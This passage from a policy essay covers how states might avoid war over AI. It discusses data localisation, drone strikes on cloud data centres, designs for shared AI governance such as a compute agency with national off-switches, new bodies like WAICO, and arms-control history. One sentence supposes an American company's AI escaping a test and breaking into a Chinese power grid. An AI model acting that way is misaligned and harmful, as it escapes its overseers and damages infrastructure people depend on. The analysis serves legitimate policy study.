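The three writers propose ways to keep the standoff from escalating. States would tell each other in advance which projects they would respond to and how, build large data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them. To distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services, they could also admit inspectors, or perhaps use AI systems that report only whether a site is following the rules. These proposals are sensible, but they require far more openness between the United States and China than either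 country's data laws now allow. Without that openness, deterrence by sabotage does not look like a reliable way to avoid a war over AI, and it might start one.

### Ties that restrain and ties that coerce

War can also become less likely when states have more to lose from it. Suppose a war between A and B would cost each of them another 15 in lost business, on top of the original 10. In the one-year example, each would then expect 25 from fighting, and the range of acceptable deals would widen to 25 to 75. Even if each side believed it had a 75% chance of winning, they could still settle on an even split.

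Trade does less to prevent a war caused by a coming shift in power. In the two-year example, B would still expect 115 from attacking now and at most 100 from waiting. Waiting would be the better choice only if B stood to lose more than 40 from fighting.

Scholars disagree about how strongly economic ties restrain governments. Dale Copeland argues that leaders care less about how much they trade today than about whether they expect it to last. A country that depends on foreign supplies and expects to lose them has a reason to fight. Japan, which got most of its oil from the United States, attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, a few months after Washington cut off the supply. Erik Gartzke gives more weight to open capital markets. Investors tend to flee when a leader threatens war, so a leader who keeps up the threat despite the losses shows that he is serious. The other side can then back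 down before fighting starts.

Dependence can also give one state power over another. Fearon reads the 1991 war over Kuwait partly as an effort to stop Iraq from controlling enough oil to pressure the countries that needed it. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call it "weaponised interdependence" when a state uses its control of a network's hubs, such as the main messaging system between banks, to spy on others or cut them off. The US government can obtain data and cut off services through American technology companies, as the CLOUD Act and the June 2026 order to Anthropic showed.

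Localisation can therefore make war either less or more likely. If a country moves its tax records home from a foreign cloud, the cloud provider's government loses a means of pressure, and hardly anyone loses business that would have made them reluctant to go to war. But if the country bans its companies from exchanging data with foreign customers, it may end trade that both sides would miss. A government that wants peace should bring sensitive records home without banning commercial exchanges, but many laws do some of both.

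The effect on war is probably small where ties are strong. Tran values the data-transfer relationship in trade between the United States and Europe at $7.1 trillion, but those countries were unlikely to fight each other anyway. Between the United States and China, where a little extra restraint would matter much more, both governments have been cutting data ties for security reasons.

Research on trade and war deals with goods and money, and no study appears to measure directly whether countries that exchange more data fight less. Such a study would be hard to do well because nobody records data crossing borders the way customs officers record goods, and the amount of data is a poor measure of its value. Cause and effect also run both ways. The Future of Privacy Forum observes that wars and trade disputes are making laws on data transfers more inward-looking. If researchers found that countries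 with few data ties fought more often, they would still have to work out whether the lack of ties caused the fighting or resulted from it.

### Where the data are when the bombs fall

A country that keeps its data at home also has to protect them there, and if it puts its records and computers in a few well-known buildings, an enemy has more to gain from striking first. A large first-strike advantage can leave no deal that both sides prefer to war. Suppose that, in the original one-year dispute, whichever side attacks first has a 65% chance of winning. Each side then needs at least 55 of the 100 to hold back, so no division satisfies both. Fearon thinks first-strike advantages are seldom that large, since the European powers of 1914 had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. More often, these advantages narrow the range of possible deals and make other problems harder to solve.

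Drone strikes damaged data centres during the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel. The United States and Israel began large airstrikes on Iran on 28 February and killed its supreme leader, as Goel (2026) reported in *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes*. On 1 March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged a site in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud providers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. Several large Emirati banks and a ride-hailing company reported disruptions.

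Amazon had three separate zones in the Emirates, each with its own power and cooling, so that customers could keep working if one failed, but the drones knocked out two. In Bahrain, Amazon lost one zone in March and urged its customers to move to other regions. Most had moved by April, when a second zone failed and the whole region became unavailable, according to *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, a Reuters report in The Times of Israel. In September, Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had kept only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirati zones. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, describes the loss as permanent.

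Customers who had copied their data abroad in time kept it. A strict localisation rule would have prohibited those copies. But foreign ownership carried a risk. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had chosen the Bahrain site because Amazon hosted American military work there. According to Tom's Hardware, an air force contractor said that classified material stayed in the United States. Amazon declined to comment on Iran's claim. If the claim is true, a Bahraini company on the same cloud was harmed because it shared a building with US military work. A purely local provider would not have given Iran that reason to attack, though Iran was attacking Gulf states that hosted American bases anyway.

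These strikes were retaliation in a war that had already begun, so they were not preventive attacks on an AI programme. They do show that a state is willing to bomb commercial data centres and can seriously damage them with drones. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had worried about hypersonic missiles, which far fewer countries have.

Until 2022, Ukrainian law kept government data out of public clouds, which meant storing it on servers inside the country. About a week before the Russian invasion, parliament changed the law, and ministries began copying important records to data centres elsewhere in Europe with help from Amazon and Microsoft. Microsoft later reported that Russia had aimed one of its early cruise missiles at a Ukrainian government data centre.

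Ukraine kept its data sovereignty when it gave up localisation, because its own parliament decided that the data could leave. It could do this because it had friendly countries to send the data to. A country on bad terms with the United States would have fewer places to put a backup, and even a friendly host can come under pressure. Encryption reduces that risk for copies that the host only stores. The government can then keep the originals at home and put copies in two or three other countries, so an enemy gains very little by bombing the originals.

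Copies of data do not replace the chips that a state needs to run its AI, which are expensive to duplicate. The Times of Israel reports that the Emirates is revising its plans for a major AI data centre and may spread it over several sites or put parts underground. After March, that is a reasonable way to protect it. But *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that even a rumour of such fortification could convince a rival that a state was preparing a bid for dominance and wanted to keep others from stopping it.

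## What would shared governance have to offer to make dominance less attractive?

Data laws and guarded data centres may protect a country, but they give its rivals no reason to stop trying to dominate AI. Shared governance could give them one, but a state that might win the race will settle for less than victory only if it expects a secure share of the benefits, protection from whoever is ahead and a say in later decisions.

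### What it takes to give up a race

Suppose two countries, A and B, are racing to build AI powerful enough to dominate the other. The winner gains 100. The loser gains nothing and suffers harm worth 40, because the winner can now dictate to it. Each side spends 10 on the race, and A has a 60% chance of winning. On average, A can expect 34 from the race (60 for the chance of winning, minus 16 for the chance of losing, minus the 10 it spends), and B can expect 6. If they built the same AI together, they would have 100 to divide. Any split that gave A more than 34 and B more than 6 would leave both better off than racing.

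But either of them might cheat. If each thinks there is a probability q that the other will secretly pull ahead and leave it with the harm of 40, A will accept a share s only if

(1 − q)s − 40q > 34

For B, the left-hand side has to exceed only 6. When q is a quarter, A needs about 59 of the 100 and B about 21, so they can still agree. When q is a third, they need 71 and 29, which add up to the full 100, so no division satisfies both if they trust each other any less.

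Protecting members from the harm of 40 would make a large difference, because A and B could then agree even if each put the risk of cheating at almost 60%. The protection would have to cover only members, though. If it also covered a state that stayed outside and lost the race, racing would become safer, and the two could agree only if each put the risk of cheating below 20%.

These numbers are invented, and they don't cover governments that want to be ahead for its own sake, because no share of the benefits would satisfy them. They also apply only if the division is final. If A holds the models and B only has a licence to use them, A can cut B's share once B has closed its own programme. B therefore needs a vote on any change to the terms, or benefits that A can't take back.

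### Benefits that a leader can take back

Benefit sharing can mean money, access to AI models, computing time or technologies that AI helps invent. Some of these are much easier to withdraw than others. The payer can stop payments, and access over the internet can end abruptly, as Anthropic's customers found in June 2026. A copy of a model is harder to take back, but it will be out of date within a year or two. Chips installed in the receiving state are also fairly hard to take back, but they eventually wear out, and the state then has to ask for more.

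The leading state, A, is least willing to give B the most secure benefits, such as a copy of a general-purpose model, because B's army could adapt it, and so could anyone who stole it from B. A would much rather share a cancer drug that its AI had designed. B would welcome the drug but would fear A's weapons as much as before, so benefits are a poor substitute for protection.

### Four designs

Proposals for shared governance differ mainly in what the leading state has to hand over. The table compares four proposals, the last of which requires the leading state to hand over nothing and so tests how far protection alone can make dominance less attractive.

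| Design | Who holds data and models | Who decides | What others receive | What happens to those who leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public data trust | A national trust holds training data, companies hold the models | Trustees who answer to a legislature | Royalties, and conditions on how companies release models | A developer loses the trust's data but keeps the models it has trained |
| Jointly run programme | The programme | Participating states | Use of the AI and part of its economic gains | A state loses access but keeps what its engineers have learned |
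| Compute agency with national off-switches | An international agency holds most advanced chips and models | The agency, though a minority of states can force a pause | Access to models, computing time, new technologies | Others can cut off its access, disable its chips or, at worst, bomb them |
| Restraint | The leading state | The leading state | Assurance that it won't threaten their survival | There is no membership, but the leading state might break its word |

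### A trust that licenses training data

The public data trust is the closest of the four to data sovereignty. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes it as a way to shift power from AI companies to the public. A writer who refuses to let a company train on her work has no bargaining power, because a few texts make no difference to a model. A trust would bargain for everyone at once. It would collect text from the open web, along with the feedback that paid workers give on models' answers, and license both to commercial developers for a percentage of their revenue. It would also check that participating developers used no other data.

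The data trust's board would manage the data on the public's behalf and report regularly to the legislature. Royalties from AI developers could support people whose work the models depend on or might replace. Canada similarly pays its artists from a levy on cassette and CD sales. Companies already earn money from AI, so payments could start at once, and they would grow as AI replaced more human work. The trust could also require audits or make developers limit how much text a user can generate.

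Chan and colleagues want the trust to be national and based in a country with many AI developers, such as the United States or Britain, because it needs legal authority over those developers. An American trust would give Americans a share of the payments and a say, but Moroccans would get neither. Several states could instead pool their data and license them jointly. But they would have little leverage unless they held most of the world's useful text, and the United States has a great deal of it. The payments might also be small. A 5% royalty on revenue of $50 billion would raise $2.5 billion a year, or $2.50 each for a billion people. That might pay for a shared data centre, but few governments would accept another state's dominance in return for one.

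Chan and colleagues argue that the political will to give a trust so much power might already exist, though critics may doubt it. They point out that public authorities were moving to regulate AI and that a lawsuit over artists' images had drawn attention to the harm it does to others. They also recognise that data generated by models could make human data less important. This problem has become more serious since 2023, because developers have learned to stretch limited text with synthetic data. A trust would have more leverage with records that developers can't generate, such as medical scans, but Chan and colleagues suggest that separate trusts may be better placed to handle health data.

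### A jointly run programme

States could also build the most advanced AI together. Supporters of a joint programme argue that people probably won't recognise when AI becomes militarily decisive until afterwards. A government that fears a rival's dominance therefore can't tell how long it can safely wait before attacking. If its own engineers worked in the leading project, it would know what the project was building and own part of the result.

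The members would accept multilateral oversight of the programme and agree on ways to slow or pause it during a dispute. They would begin with easy commitments and make them stricter over time. For example, they might first test each other's models, then share a data centre, and only later close their own advanced projects.

In principle, a joint programme offers states a share of the gains, protection and a say in decisions. But the leading state would have to give up its lead. Supporters reply that joint development would bring about the same economic gains from AI as a race, with a much lower risk of war and of losing control of the technology. This argument is plausible for the world as a whole but less convincing for the leading state, which would have to divide the gains and lose a military advantage that it may value more than money.

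Members of a joint programme would also have to be convinced that none of them was secretly running a better one. The programme would also be hard to reconcile with data sovereignty. To be useful in hospitals or power stations, a model has to learn from their records, so each member would have to let foreign colleagues train models on data that its own laws may bar from leaving the country.

### An agency that its members can switch off

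A more elaborate design builds on the deterrence by sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe. An international agency would gather most of the world's advanced chips at a few monitored sites, and nobody could use more than a set amount of computing power for AI research anywhere else. The limit would fall as developers learned to do more with fewer chips. Members would use the agency's models for approved purposes and share the technologies the models helped to invent. In time, they would also receive computing power partly according to their population and needs.

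The agency could punish violators by cutting off their access to its best models, then to all its advanced models and, in the gravest cases, to computing power. Members would also hold powers of their own, so they wouldn't have to trust the agency. A minority of members, perhaps 30%, could shut down chips remotely. The sites housing the chips would be far from cities, so that a state could bomb them as a last resort without killing many people.

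With 40 members and one vote each, any 12 members could use the off-switches. This would protect small countries if a great power took control of the agency. But it would also let any 12 governments threaten to shut off the agency's AI in other members' hospitals and power stations. Requiring more votes would make such blackmail harder, but would also make it easier for a powerful bloc to shield a dangerous project from being shut down.

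Critics doubt that the United States would give up its advantage, and they worry that an agency with most of the world's advanced chips would itself become dominant. Supporters reply that the United States has more to lose from a race, because nuclear-armed rivals might attack its data centres before it could secure its lead. They would limit the agency's use of advanced AI to purposes such as making AI safer and strengthening defences, though they accept that some danger would remain. To put pressure on reluctant states, other governments could announce in advance which AI developments they would treat as threats. Such warnings might lead a government to negotiate, but they might also lead it to speed up its AI development.

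The agency would leave its members little data sovereignty, because it would monitor everything its models exchanged with the outside world. A hospital that used the models would have to send its patients' scans to a site abroad, where foreign officials would monitor them. A country that wanted to keep such data at home would have to do without the best AI.

### A leader that binds itself

Under restraint, the leading state keeps its AI and offers other countries only protection. Patell and Guest examine this offer as an American promise not to threaten other countries' survival. A promise alone would not be enough, so they look for ways to make it credible.

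Shared governance could make dominance less attractive by attaching heavy penalties to broken promises. A president could publicly vow to respect other countries' sovereignty, but the vow would reassure adversaries only if even an aggressive government would lose more than it could gain by breaking it. If a government valued dominance at 100 and the reputation it would lose at 20, the vow would reassure nobody. Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit.

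The alternative is what they call a foreclosure guarantee, a step after which the United States would find it difficult or impossible to overpower its adversaries. Other states would then have less need to guess at its intentions. They consider practical measures such as writing respect for sovereignty into the specifications that govern how AI models behave, using hardware to keep AI from having certain capabilities, and reforming how the government uses AI internally. Their more speculative ones include escrow, in which a third party would typically hold something that neither side could use alone.

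Foreign governments would still need to check many of these measures. They could read a published specification, for instance, but they couldn't easily find out whether the American army was running a different model.

Some Americans would object to making concessions to adversaries. Patell and Guest reply that restraint serves the United States, because a preventive war with a nearly equal power would do the country extreme harm even if it had a good chance of winning. They note that at times during the Cold War, the United States designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the ability to win a nuclear war.

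It makes sense to ask the government for restraint even though companies build the AI, because the government can buy what the companies make, and adversaries may not see much difference between the two. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that played the board game Go better than any human. The military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

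Restraint might not have to be permanent, because an adversary that expects to catch up needs reassurance only until it does. But Patell and Guest accept that their measures would probably not fully reassure an adversary that was certain the United States wanted to abuse dominance and would achieve it.

In the earlier example, restraint weakens B's incentive to race but does not remove it. B can expect 6 if it competes with A and suffers a harm of 40 if it drops out alone, so competing is better by 46. If A could convince B that losing would bring no harm, competing would still be better by 30, because B would still have a prize to race for. A foreclosure guarantee could do more if it also made the prize smaller, by ruling out whatever the winner might have gained through coercion.

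### Two new organisations in China

Two international bodies founded in China in 2026 have much looser arrangements. The World Data Organization began work in Beijing on 30 March. Digital Watch's *World Data Organisation launches in Beijing to advance global data governance* (2026) describes it as a non-governmental, non-profit platform that aims to narrow the data gap between rich and poor countries, get more value out of data and support the digital economy. The gap is large, with digitally deliverable services making up over 60% of service exports from advanced economies but only 15% of those from the least developed countries.

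The World Data Organization seeks to protect countries' rights to develop data while respecting privacy, security and business interests. It deals only with data, but as a non-governmental body it can't make a state share them or keep them within its borders. It can host discussions and draft rules that governments can choose to adopt.

The World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) has more potential authority because its members are states. Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* reports that the founders who signed in Shanghai on 16 July included Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. None belonged to the G7 or the European Union, according to The Business Times' *Waico*. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that Brunei, Togo,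 Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July. By November, WAICO had 38 founding members.

WAICO's founding agreement makes it an independent intergovernmental organisation, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. China Daily's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) says the agreement also commits WAICO to the purposes of the UN Charter and to "extensive consultation, joint contribution, and shared benefits". *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body of mostly post-Soviet states, lists its main functions as harmonising technical standards, making AI products work together and supporting open-source software. Neither account mentions any duty for members to share a model, reveal what a data centre is for, limit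 a capability or let data cross a border.

Other sources also describe WAICO's work as voluntary cooperation. Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026) mentions joint research and reducing inequalities. *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026), from the Russian business site Klerk.ru, adds that WAICO will help members coordinate their national AI strategies and use AI in industry and medicine. It also reports that Russia accepted the agreement by a government decree that took effect on 26 November.

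On 6 November, China's legislature approved the agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) (Beijing Daily, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*, 2026). A foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first country to ratify it and that WAICO would focus on practical cooperation and on helping poorer countries build their AI abilities (Yicai, *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺*, 2026).

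At WAICO's first summit, in Beijing, an Iranian diplomat called for all countries to have fair and affordable access to computing power and AI models, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Such benefits might persuade a state to give up a race, but Iran, a founding member, was still asking for them. The diplomat also wanted governments to counter the military use of AI, and he said the United States and Israel had used AI in their war against Iran.

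WAICO offers smaller countries a place in the discussion. KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes UN Secretary-General António Guterres as saying at the launch conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table." But WAICO can't protect its members from American dominance while the United States stays outside, and none of its stated aims would restrain China. The Business Times suggests that WAICO could still shape how the world uses AI without formal authority. Technical standards are a likely way to do this, because a ministry in Laos that builds its services around Chinese models will find it costly to switch.

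### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China, the most likely contenders for dominance, have made a few direct arrangements. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the White House announced a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what the two sides would have to tell each other.

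The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two governments to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. They could then judge each other's safety claims more easily, but sharing a method doesn't oblige either side to share its test results.

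So far, these arrangements cover only communication. They could still prevent a war that neither side wanted. If an American company's AI escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese electricity network, Washington could use the channel to explain before Beijing mistook the break-in for an attack. Beijing would have to decide whether to believe the explanation, since a government that had ordered such an attack would probably say the same thing.

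Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". VOA found that no written statement from the talks included this.

Bessent also described the understanding more narrowly, as a rule that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a person involved. A drone that picked its own target in a border skirmish would break a rule that covered every military decision, but might not break one that covered only major operations. "Involved" is vague too, because it could describe a general who spends a day on a plan or an officer who approves a hundred targets an hour. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that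 without clear limits on which decisions people must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

The understanding doesn't cover data or the capabilities of either side's AI, and Bessent said it had nothing to do with competition. In the same week, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, so it is hard to imagine him handing American chips to an international agency.

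The two presidents were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. They could put the November understanding in writing and list the decisions that a person must make, without either side giving up chips or data. Each would still have trouble checking that the other complied, because nobody can tell from a missile's flight whether a person or a program chose its target.

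## What does the history of arms control show?

Rival governments have had to check each other's promises about weapons for more than a century. Some put an industry under a common authority, some let each other's inspectors in, and others relied on spies and satellites. A handful of famous cases show how much each method required states to reveal, which matters for a claim that states should keep control of their own data. Such a small set of famous cases can't show how often the methods work.

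### Coal and steel under one authority

Armies in the 1940s needed coal and steel for nearly every weapon, and the Ruhr valley in western Germany produced a lot of both. After the Second World War, the Allies restricted production there. Carleton University's *The European Coal and Steel Community* says that France also wanted the Saarland, another industrial region, permanently separated from West Germany. The West German government wanted the Saarland back and objected to the controls on its industry.

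In May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed putting all French and German coal and steel production under a common High Authority, whose decisions would bind both countries. He said war between them would then become "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible" (European Union, *Schuman Declaration May 1950*). Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg joined them in the European Coal and Steel Community, which began work in 1952.

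The High Authority's strongest powers concerned information. The treaty, in the English text published by CVCE (1997), a Luxembourg research centre, allowed it to do the following:

- It could demand information from firms and check it. A firm that evaded this duty or knowingly lied faced a fine of up to 1% of its annual turnover, and daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover.
- It could make firms submit their investment plans in advance. If a plan depended on subsidies that the treaty banned, the firm could pay for it only with its own money.
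- In a severe slump it could set production quotas, if the member states' ministers agreed, and fine firms up to the value of what they produced in breach of them.

Firms could appeal the High Authority's decisions to a court, but an appeal did not suspend a decision unless the court ordered it. The High Authority had to keep business secrets, and firms could sue it for damages if it leaked them.

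The checks could be intrusive. In a 1959 court case, the High Authority claimed the right to read a firm's records on products outside the treaty, according to a decision reproduced by Sdu, a Dutch legal publisher. It argued that a firm with mixed production had a single, indivisible set of accounts. In 1977 the European Commission, which had taken over the High Authority's work, ordered a check at a steelworks in Völklingen, in the Saarland. Its officials were to hand over the order immediately before they started and could enter the company's archives, according to the *Commission Decision of 27 July 1977* (1977).

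France and Germany have not fought since, and CVCE's *'ECSC project'* says that the Community "served as a guarantor of peace". But they were unlikely to fight in the 1950s anyway. The victors had divided Germany into four occupation zones, according to The Insider, and West Germany had no army until 1955. American troops protected both countries against the Soviet Union. Engelsberg Ideas' *America’s role in the creation of Europe’s postwar prosperity* also credits American officials with doing much to end the Franco-German security dilemma.

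The High Authority could not have made war materially impossible either. It had no police, so a government bent on war could have seized its own steelworks. It also could not always use the powers it had on paper. In 1959, when unsold coal was piling up, the member states' ministers refused to let it impose quotas.

The European Coal and Steel Community probably did more to make Germany's recovery tolerable to France than to stop a war. West Germany accepted the High Authority because it replaced the victors' controls with controls that also bound France. In return, France got early warning of what German industry was building. The arrangement shows that states can give up much of their secrecy about an industry that matters in war. But France and West Germany did so under the protection of a much stronger ally, and the United States and China have no such ally in common.

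### Atomic energy in 1946

Four years before Schuman's proposal, the United States had suggested pooling the nuclear industry. The Acheson–Lilienthal report, which American officials and scientists wrote for the State Department in March 1946, started from a problem with inspection. A country that enriches uranium or runs reactors for peaceful purposes does much of the work needed for a bomb, so inspectors at a national plant would have to judge what its owners intended.

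The report proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants. Countries would keep only harmless activities, such as medical research. Any national enrichment plant would break the rules, so inspectors would not have to guess at anyone's intentions. The authority would also spread its plants across several countries, so that if one government seized those on its soil, the others would have time to respond.

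Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had put in charge of the negotiations, presented a revised version to the United Nations in June. He added punishments for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to block them. The United States would stop making bombs and give up those it had only after the control system was working. The Soviet Union wanted states to ban and destroy atomic weapons first and then agree on controls, and it refused to give up its veto.

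Either plan would have left one side exposed. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and plants to foreigners while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before it could check that nobody else was building any. In December a UN commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it was never adopted. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

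A better sequence probably would not have saved the plan. In August 1945, Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and he showed no sign of stopping. The United States tested two bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, during the talks, and Congress restricted the sharing of atomic secrets even with allies. The dispute over sequence still matters because proposals for AI raise the same question. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, for example, proposes that governments build the means to monitor and restrict AI before they halt its development. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that plans for an international monopoly on advanced AI meet some of the same obstacles as the plans of 1946.

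### Inspectors from next door

Argentina and Brazil inspect each other's nuclear sites, but each country still owns and runs its own plants. In the 1980s each had a programme to enrich uranium outside full international inspection, and each suspected that the other might build a bomb. Their presidents began visiting each other's nuclear plants in 1987. In 1991 the two countries founded a joint agency to keep accounts of all their nuclear material. Each country declares what it holds, and inspectors from the other country check its sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, also checks both.

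Neither country has built a bomb, and the agency still operates. But other changes probably did as much as the agency to end the rivalry. The two countries had settled a long dispute over dams on the Paraná river in 1979, and civilians had replaced military rulers in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985. The new governments wanted to rein in their own armed forces, and foreign inspectors helped them do that. The agency's record is therefore good evidence that mutual inspection can make an improving relationship more secure, but poor evidence that inspection can start the improvement.

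Even a state that accepts nuclear inspections may limit what inspectors see. In 2004 Brazil put up panels to hide the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant from the IAEA, saying it had to protect its technology. After months of talks, inspectors accepted a partial view because they could still measure the uranium that went in and came out.

### Battleships without inspectors

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships and other large warships without inspections. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, and it stopped nearly all construction of new battleships for ten years. Each government kept its own navy and told the others the basic details of its new ships.

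Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that spies and newspapers could check for violations. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open. A British official wrote in 1921 that "it would not be long before the Admiralty heard" of a new one. Spies might miss a ship that was slightly too heavy, but governments thought small violations hardly mattered.

The limits on large warships suppressed competition in building them until the mid-1930s. But the powers spent more on cruisers, because the treaty limited the size of each cruiser and not how many a navy could have. In 1930 they agreed to limit the number as well. The limits on warships saved money, but the governments had other reasons to economise. The First World War had left most of them short of money, and Britain and the United States did not want to fight each other.

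Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, and it was free of the treaty's limits from the end of 1936. Secret cheating did not cause the treaty's collapse, which Coe and Vaynman attribute to political changes in Japan and Germany. The other powers could see what Japan was doing, but this did not make Japan want to stay.

### Germ weapons on trust

Governments took a greater risk with the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972. It bans developing, making and stockpiling germ weapons but does not provide for inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking the ban can complain to the UN Security Council, but the permanent members, which then included the Soviet Union, can each veto an investigation.

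Soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet government secretly expanded its germ weapons programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and officials blamed bad meat. The United States suspected the truth but could not prove it. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

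Inspections might not have caught the Soviet Union cheating, because a vaccine factory can also grow anthrax. Soviet leaders may have cheated partly because they thought the United States was doing the same. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections, arguing that visits would reveal its biological defences and companies' trade secrets without reliably catching cheats. The convention has had some value, since most members appear to have obeyed it. But many of them had little military use for germs, so they gave up little by complying.

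### Why states refuse to be inspected

The American objection of 2001 is an example of what Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control, the trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors who can tell whether a state is cheating can often also learn how to attack it.

Their model has two states. State B could secretly develop a weapon, and state A wants to stop it. A offers B a reward for not arming and threatens to withdraw it if B cheats. Leaving out a small discount for future gains, B keeps the deal if

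[λ + τ(1 − λ)]R ≥ λG − k

λ is the chance that an attempt to build the weapon succeeds before A can react, and τ is the chance that A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. R is the reward B would lose if A found out, G is what B would gain from having the weapon instead of being caught, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected penalty for cheating, and the right side is the expected profit.

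Suppose R is 20, G is 50 and k is 1. If B's chance of quick success is 20%, A needs at least a 31% chance of detecting an attempt. If B's chance is 40%, A needs about a 92% chance. States therefore have to watch each other much more closely when they can build a weapon quickly.

Better detection may also tempt A to attack B, because inspectors may pick up military secrets. Suppose the deal is worth 60 to A, attacking B would be worth 50 if there were no inspections, and each ten percentage points of detection adds 2 to the value of an attack. Once detection passes 50%, A would do better by attacking than by keeping the deal. In the first case, any level between 31% and 50% would reassure A and still be safe for B, but in the second case no level would do both.

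Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, the two states could always agree, however tempting the weapon was. With perfect detection, A would know at once that B had begun to arm and could react as it would have without a deal. A would lose nothing by trying the deal, and both would save the cost of arming. The article's online appendix extends the model to let both states arm, and the main results hold.

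Their evidence comes from three rivalries that together account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries.

Saddam Hussein had suspended Iraq's nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but he still obstructed inspectors, mostly at his palaces and at the Special Security Office. That office had hidden the weapons programmes, but it also guarded him. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, he and his officials discuss whether giving in to inspectors would endanger the regime. American officials took his obstruction as a sign that he had weapons to hide.

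Between the world wars, governments agreed to limit battleships but could not agree to limit armies and air forces. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, so only inspectors could have checked that states were complying. Britain refused to admit inspectors because they would have seen how few military supplies it had, which a minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". The United States feared that Japan would learn too much from inspections about American defences in the Philippines.

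A proposal to freeze nuclear missile forces failed in 1964. A similar agreement, SALT I, succeeded in 1972 because satellites could by then count missile silos. The 1987 INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles needed inspections, since lorries could move those missiles around at night. The United States first demanded access to any site at any time, then realised that it could not accept such access to its own factories. Negotiators settled for limited inspections that included one missile factory, where a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles.

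These histories fit the model well, and the INF talks are especially persuasive because the same two rivals went from deadlock to agreement after they changed the inspections. Coe and Vaynman go too far in concluding that the Iraq war would not have happened without the trade-off. Removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998, so some leaders might have wanted to invade whatever the inspectors found.

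The theory also assumes that a state will punish any cheating it detects. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the United States is usually reluctant to call out violations because it wants to protect negotiations. The INF Treaty gives this objection some support, since the United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of breaking the treaty but did not withdraw until 2019. If a state that cheats can expect five years of complaints before a stronger response, even excellent detection will deter it less than the model predicts.

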